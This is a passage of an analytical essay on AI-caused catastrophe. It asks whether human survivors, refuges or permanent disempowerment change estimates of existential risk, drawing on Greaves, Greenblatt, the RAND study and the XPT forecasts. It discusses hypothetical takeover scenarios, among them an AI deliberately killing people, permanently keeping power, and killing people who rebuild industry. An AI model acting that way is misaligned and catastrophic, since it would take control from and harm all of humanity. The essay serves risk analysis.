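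Not everyone would necessarily starve, since many people have income besides wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, partly through income from investments. In the example, anyone who owns a field receives 500 times as much rent. The danger is greatest for people who own nothing, and for owners whose property rights nobody enforces. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that governments might become less responsive to people once they no longer depend on human workers and taxpayers.

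#### Poor land as a refuge

A commenter on *Wages under superintelligence* objects that people could ignore the machine economy altogether. The Amish, the Inuit and the Sentinelese, who live on an isolated island in the Indian Ocean, already live much of their lives outside the modern economy, and the commenter asks why such communities would disappear.

The Amish and the Sentinelese might survive if they kept their land. But American property law currently protects Amish land, and the Indian government keeps outsiders away from the Sentinelese. These communities are evidence that people can live without modern industry, but not that a much stronger economy would leave them alone if nothing protected them. The Beothuk had no such protection, and trappers followed them even into the poorest part of Newfoundland.

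Land that is poor for farming may be good for machines. Patel (2026), in *The desert may be worth more than farmland once you price compute*, cites a rough calculation that 10 acres of solar panels could run a megawatt of AI chips, which might make empty desert more valuable than the world's best farmland. If that is right, the Sahara and central Australia would be among the worst places to hide from a solar-powered economy. Cold, steep and cloudy places, such as the wet valleys of southern Chile, would be better.

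Even there, prices would change as the machine economy grew. If rents rose 500-fold, land that now rents for a five-hundredth as much as good farmland would rent for what good farmland does today. Expansion might halt at the edge of such land for some years and then resume. The land would remain a refuge only if the machine economy stopped growing, moved most of its growth into space or had no use for the land however large it grew. Heat and pollution from elsewhere would also have to stay at levels people could survive.

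### Deliberate elimination when time is unlimited

An AI that wanted everyone dead would not have to wait for its industry to make the Earth uninhabitable. Yet the RAND team that Michael Vermeer described in Scientific American judged that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about even on purpose, though not impossible. The team had set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. It ended up less certain of that, and thought that someone might create an AI with all the capabilities needed to cause extinction, perhaps without intending to.

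Critics reply that an AI would not need to cause extinction in a single campaign. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of roughly 9 million people, surrendered in May 1940 after bombing killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained lasting control in a similar way would have unlimited time to decide what to do with everyone still alive.

This is a strong objection to using the RAND study as reassurance about what follows a takeover. Two of the obstacles the team identified would be gone, since the AI would already control the important physical systems and would no longer need to hide what it was doing. People in hiding would also be more likely to be found the longer they hid. A group with a 1% chance of discovery each year has a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying hidden for a thousand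 years.

But unlimited time matters only if the AI has a reason to use it. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for an AI that wants people dead, and weaker for one that wanted only power and already has it. The RAND conclusions are still useful for the period before a takeover, when people could notice an attempt and resist.

By Greenblatt's estimates, when an AI actively wants people dead, extinction follows in half of the cases that kill a large share of people (4% out of 8%). When the deaths are a side effect of industrial expansion, the share is 60% (15% out of 25%). These estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much, but they don't suggest that mass killing is more likely to end in extinction when it is intended.

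The history of other species suggests that an indifferent AI would take the resources people live on, but people who cleared land usually left some habitat elsewhere. An AI expansion that overheated the planet or blocked the Sun would affect every place at once, so killing the last survivors would not require finding them.

### Living under an AI that stays in power

An AI could keep a great many people alive if that were one of its goals. Growing crops under lamps takes about 10 kilowatts per person, according to the earlier estimate for the United States, so feeding 8.3 billion people this way would take about 83 terawatts. That is more than four times the world's present energy use, but less than 0.2% of the 51,000 terawatts that machines use in the heat example. The AI could feed people with less energy by leaving some farmland under an open sky.

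These people might live comfortably, with good food and medicine, but they would depend on an actor they could neither persuade nor replace. If its priorities changed, they could lose everything at once, as the Yora did on a small scale when the missionaries nursing them went on leave. People in a sealed shelter on a ruined planet would have nowhere else to get food or air.

People whom the AI ignored would be more independent but would have to remain unimportant to it. They could farm, have children and perhaps restore some of the trades of earlier centuries. Rebuilding advanced industry would be much riskier. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another, and that killing them would be easier for an AI than watching them forever. Building a new computer factory could therefore lead the AI to kill people it had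 previously ignored.

A participant in the exchange with Soares disagrees about how hard it would be to watch people, arguing that several guard AIs per person would use little energy compared with human bodies and could also maintain people's homes. The participant concludes that an AI that cared slightly about people would not need to kill them or keep their technology primitive. Soares thinks it unlikely that humanity would survive but be permanently confined to the solar system with primitive tools. He expects death to be the usual outcome if AI systems don't share human values.

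Some survivors might live in places that the machines had not reached. If machines covered 0.1% of the land and doubled their area every year, they would cover all of it in about ten years. After five years they would occupy only about 3%, and most remote communities might not have noticed any change. These people's best hope would be that something stopped the expansion while the planet was still habitable, such as a breakdown, a war between AIs that left some regions alone, or an agreement to grow elsewhere.

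Greenblatt's estimate covers the first 300 years after a takeover. The 75% chance that someone survives therefore includes futures in which people live in shelters for that whole period and die later, when the AI stops supplying them.

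## Whether survivors change an assessment of existential risk

If a group survives for 300 years in a shelter that an AI supplies, humanity has avoided extinction, but on most definitions it has still suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether the prospect of survivors should lower an estimate of existential risk depends on how the term is defined and on whether the survivors or their descendants could ever recover what they had lost.

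### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe is probably the most cited. The 2013 version defines it as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), considers the two essentially equivalent but prefers to use expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. On her definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

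If a few survivors farmed at subsistence level forever, all three definitions would count this as an existential catastrophe. Greaves also counts a permanent fall in the number of people the Earth can support, even if it does not make extinction more likely. Her example is extreme climate change, but losing farmland to machines could have the same effect.

The definitions can give different answers when survivors have some chance of recovering. In a note, Ord considers reading "potential" as the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects that almost nothing would reduce potential in this sense. In her example, a worldwide dictatorship will probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, yet she thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe. The same reasoning would apply to a few thousand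 survivors with a 1% chance of outlasting the machines.

Expected value takes the size of that chance into account. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

expected value lost > α × expected value that immediate extinction would destroy,

where α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. Suppose survivors have a chance *r* of regaining a future as good as the one people can expect today, and otherwise have a future worth almost nothing by comparison. The event then destroys a share 1 − *r*. If *r* is 30%, the loss is 70%, which is an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not with α at 90%. If *r* is 1%, it is an existential catastrophe with either value. If *r* is 97% or more, as Rodriguez estimates for a collapse whose cause has ended, it is not one with either.

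An existential catastrophe can also happen before anyone dies. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to make its rule permanent and keeps this secret, so that people go on hoping to overthrow it. She thinks the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, and that discovering the secret years later is only evidence of it. Updating the probabilities would give a different answer, because expected value falls when people learn the secret. Greaves therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which considers only what the discovery itself would cause. If machines displaced people slowly, the catastrophe might likewise occur when people lost their last realistic means of stopping them, possibly while 8 billion people were still alive.

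Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions cover intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. Greaves argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient, or if it creates large numbers of lives that go well. On this view, humans could go extinct without an existential catastrophe, and one could still happen if humans survived. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that human extinction would end humanity's prospects, but they accept that their classification would have to change if successors were counted.

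### Working out the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki treat three outcomes as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people live on but can never restore enough of their technology and institutions for a viable future. If *p* is the chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once that has happened, then

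existential risk through catastrophe = *p* × (1 − *Q*).

They give no numbers, so the 10% chance of catastrophe in this table is only an illustration.

| After the catastrophe | *Q* | Existential risk | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause passes | 0.9 | 1% | 1% at most |
| An AI stays in power for good | Near 0 | Near 10% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is based on Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction. In the other 7.5%, people survive but never regain any influence. If better shelters cut the chance of extinction after a takeover from 25% to 5%, extinction risk would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%, but existential risk would stay near 10%.

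Nobody knows whether an AI's power would last. If there were a 30% chance that it ended in time for people to recover as in the first row, *Q* would be 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and existential risk would be 7.3%.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the loss is permanent, which is hard to establish. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that a loss is permanent. An AI that had ruled for 300 years might still break down in the next century. Anyone who sets *Q* near zero would have to explain why the AI would keep its power, for example because it could repair its own hardware and prevent any rival from appearing.

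Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment does not generally give *Q*, because the outcomes overlap. Suppose people have a 75% chance of surviving and a 5% chance of keeping or regaining influence. People can have influence only if they are alive, so the chance of both is 5%, not the 3.75% that multiplying gives.

The formula also leaves out existential outcomes that involve no catastrophe. For example, people could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they had permanently lost control, without anyone starving. If this had a 5% chance of happening without a catastrophe, total existential risk in the second row would be about 15%. A count of deaths would not reflect the added risk, because everyone would have survived.

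### How forecasts count survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political questions. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years and counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

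The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and its companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*. The last column is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
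| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

Both groups thought that an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. They expected survivors in most cases, though. Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed almost sixfold about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but only slightly about how often one would end in extinction. The existence of survivors was therefore not the main thing dividing them. (The ratios are rough, because each divides the median answer to one question by the median answer to another, and only 13 nuclear experts answered.)

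Forecasters expected a nuclear war to hit mainly the Northern Hemisphere and to spare places such as the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands. Some expected remote communities to survive an AI catastrophe too, but others replied that AI systems might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The thresholds fit death by neglect badly. If a loss of food killed 2% of people every year, about 9.6% would die in five years, just under the threshold for a catastrophe. After 50 years, ignoring births, 64% would be dead. A world with 4,000 people would count as extinct, although several peoples in Brazil recovered from far fewer. Any outcome with between 5,000 and about 7.5 billion survivors counts as a catastrophe without extinction, whether the survivors are rebuilding their cities or living in an AI's shelters.

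Neither forecast is therefore an estimate of existential risk. That risk would be closer to the experts' 12% than to their 3% if an AI that caused a catastrophe always kept its power, and closer to the 3% if it always lost power and survivors usually recovered.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, as participants last changed them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released it. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for 2200 was 3%. The increase between 2100 and 2200 could come from later takeovers, or from survivors of an earlier takeover dying out after 2100.

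It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

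#### Questions that combine extinction with disempowerment

Many surveys of AI risk give no information about survivors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in AI and asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who received the most general version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Someone could have answered 5% because they thought everyone might die or because they thought everyone might live without power.

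The Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this framing. The informal "probability of doom" estimates that researchers often give have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01% to 99.9% and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

Newer surveys mostly still use the combined question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a version of it with the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People who attend such events are more likely than most to be worried, so neither result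 represents experts in general.

In a comment on the February survey, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's remained. Respondents who gave the same probability may therefore have had very different futures in mind.

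The most recent separate forecasts of deaths are from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The published results do not include an extinction forecast. If the ratio from the XPT's AI experts still held, the 10% chance would correspond to a 2.5% chance of extinction, as in the earlier example. But that ratio dates from 2022, and a different panel made the new forecasts.

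### The case that survival changes only the form of the loss

Some people who worry about existential risk care mainly about how much the future could contain. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises this reasoning but reports a low estimate that 10^16 people could still live, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. The 8.3 billion people alive now are less than a millionth of that number. If future lives were about as good as present ones, a total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, would consider losing the future about a million times worse than losing everyone alive today.

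A small group of survivors would then make little difference. If 83 million people remained and their descendants lasted as long as humanity otherwise would have, 99% of those future lives would still be lost. If 8,300 remained, the loss would be 99.9999%. If the survivors led miserable lives, someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness might think extinction would have been better.

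This argument is strong for survivors who can never recover, but it is a poor reason to dismiss survivors who might. Even a 1% chance of regaining a future of 10^16 lives has an expected value of 10^14 lives, about 12,000 times the number of people alive today. Someone who cares only about the long-term future should therefore care very much whether anyone survives, unless the chance of recovery is extremely small.

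The chance that survivors would regain control may be extremely small. If, as Soares suggests, an AI killed people who tried to rebuild advanced technology, the communities most likely to survive would be those least able to regain power. They could only wait for the AI to fail or to give control back. Greaves notes that an unlikely escape of this kind would not mean the original takeover had been harmless. She would call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value as dramatically as the catastrophe lowered it.

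### The case that survival matters anyway

The number of deaths matters on almost any ethical view, whatever happens in the long run. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a takeover. Reducing the share of people it kills by ten percentage points, for example from 50% to 40%, would save 83 million lives on average. This is reason enough to care how an AI would treat people it had defeated, even if it never gave back control.

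Many philosophers also reject the idea that extinction is bad mainly because it prevents future people from existing. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause. Other views also prioritize people who already exist. The table compares these views with the view that the long-term future matters most.

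| Outcome | If the long-term future matters most | If people alive today matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Total loss | Total loss |
| 8,300 people live, and their descendants recover | Much smaller loss | Almost total loss |
| 8,300 people live but never regain influence | Almost total loss | Almost total loss |
| Everyone lives comfortably but never regains influence | Almost total loss, unless the AI's own future is valuable | Much smaller loss |

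On the second view, what matters is whether billions of people live, so a few thousand survivors hardly make the catastrophe less terrible when more than 99.999% of people have died. The two views differ most about comfortable disempowerment, which is nearly as bad as extinction on the first view and far better on the second. It could still be a serious loss for the people involved, since many value freedom and a say in their future as well as comfort.

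Some philosophers value humanity's continued existence for its own sake but do not think that having more future people would be better. For them, even 8,300 survivors could preserve much of what matters if their descendants lasted. This gives small remote refuges a value that they lack if only the number of lives counts.

#### What refuges are worth

The value of refuges also depends on whether the cause lasts. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the cause will pass, and a network of refuges raises *Q* from 0.8 to 0.9. Existential risk falls from 2% to 1%. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% without building refuges would reduce existential risk only to 1.8%.

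Now suppose an AI would stay in power after the catastrophe, and the refuges give survivors just a 1% chance of ever regaining influence. The refuges then reduce existential risk from 10% to 9.9%, while the same cut in the chance of catastrophe reduces it to 9%. Refuges are therefore a much better defence against a nuclear winter than against a permanent AI takeover, where prevention matters far more. They could still save many lives in a takeover if the AI left them alone.

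Refuges might also make some catastrophes look less frightening to the people who could prevent them. A government that thought a few well-stocked islands would prevent extinction might take greater risks with AI. That would be a mistake even if the government were right about the islands, because everyone else could die and the islanders might never regain control of the future.

### Studying extinction apart from longtermist ethics

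Cremer and Kemp object to building a view of the ideal future into the study of extinction. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe would cover both extinction in a nuclear war and a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange, but few surveys have tested it.

Their objection matters most for survivors who recover only partly. Suppose the machines stop, and ten million people live well as farmers for the next million years but never rebuild industry. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in settling space would see an enormous loss, while someone who cares mainly about freedom, equality or virtue might see a good future. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this was an existential catastrophe.

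Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields:

- **Extinction ethics** concerns how good or bad human extinction would be.
- **Existential ethics** concerns which kinds of society and future are worth having.
- **Catastrophic risk** concerns the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes.
- **Extinction risk** concerns what makes human extinction more or less likely.

People with very different values could work together on the last two, estimating how much food a region would lose, how many people would starve and whether the survivors could have children, without first agreeing on humanity's potential. Forecasters already do part of this when they use a clear threshold, such as fewer than 5,000 people alive. Extinction is also easier to agree on than dystopia, because most people would want to avoid extinction, even if their reasons differ.

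Disempowerment is harder to separate from ethics. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling it existential involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. But leaving it out would not make an assessment neutral. In the worked example, reporting only the 2.5% risk of extinction would omit a further 7.5% risk that people live permanently under an AI's control. Greaves points out that even people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad may want to avoid a permanent totalitarian takeover. Cremer and Kemp accept that the fields will overlap and that decisions about acceptable risks require some debate about values.

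Giving separate estimates for deaths, extinction, collapse and disempowerment would let readers apply their own values and would prevent a common misunderstanding. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. A reader misled by those reports who learned that some people would probably survive might decide that Ord's estimate was too high, although it already includes futures with survivors.
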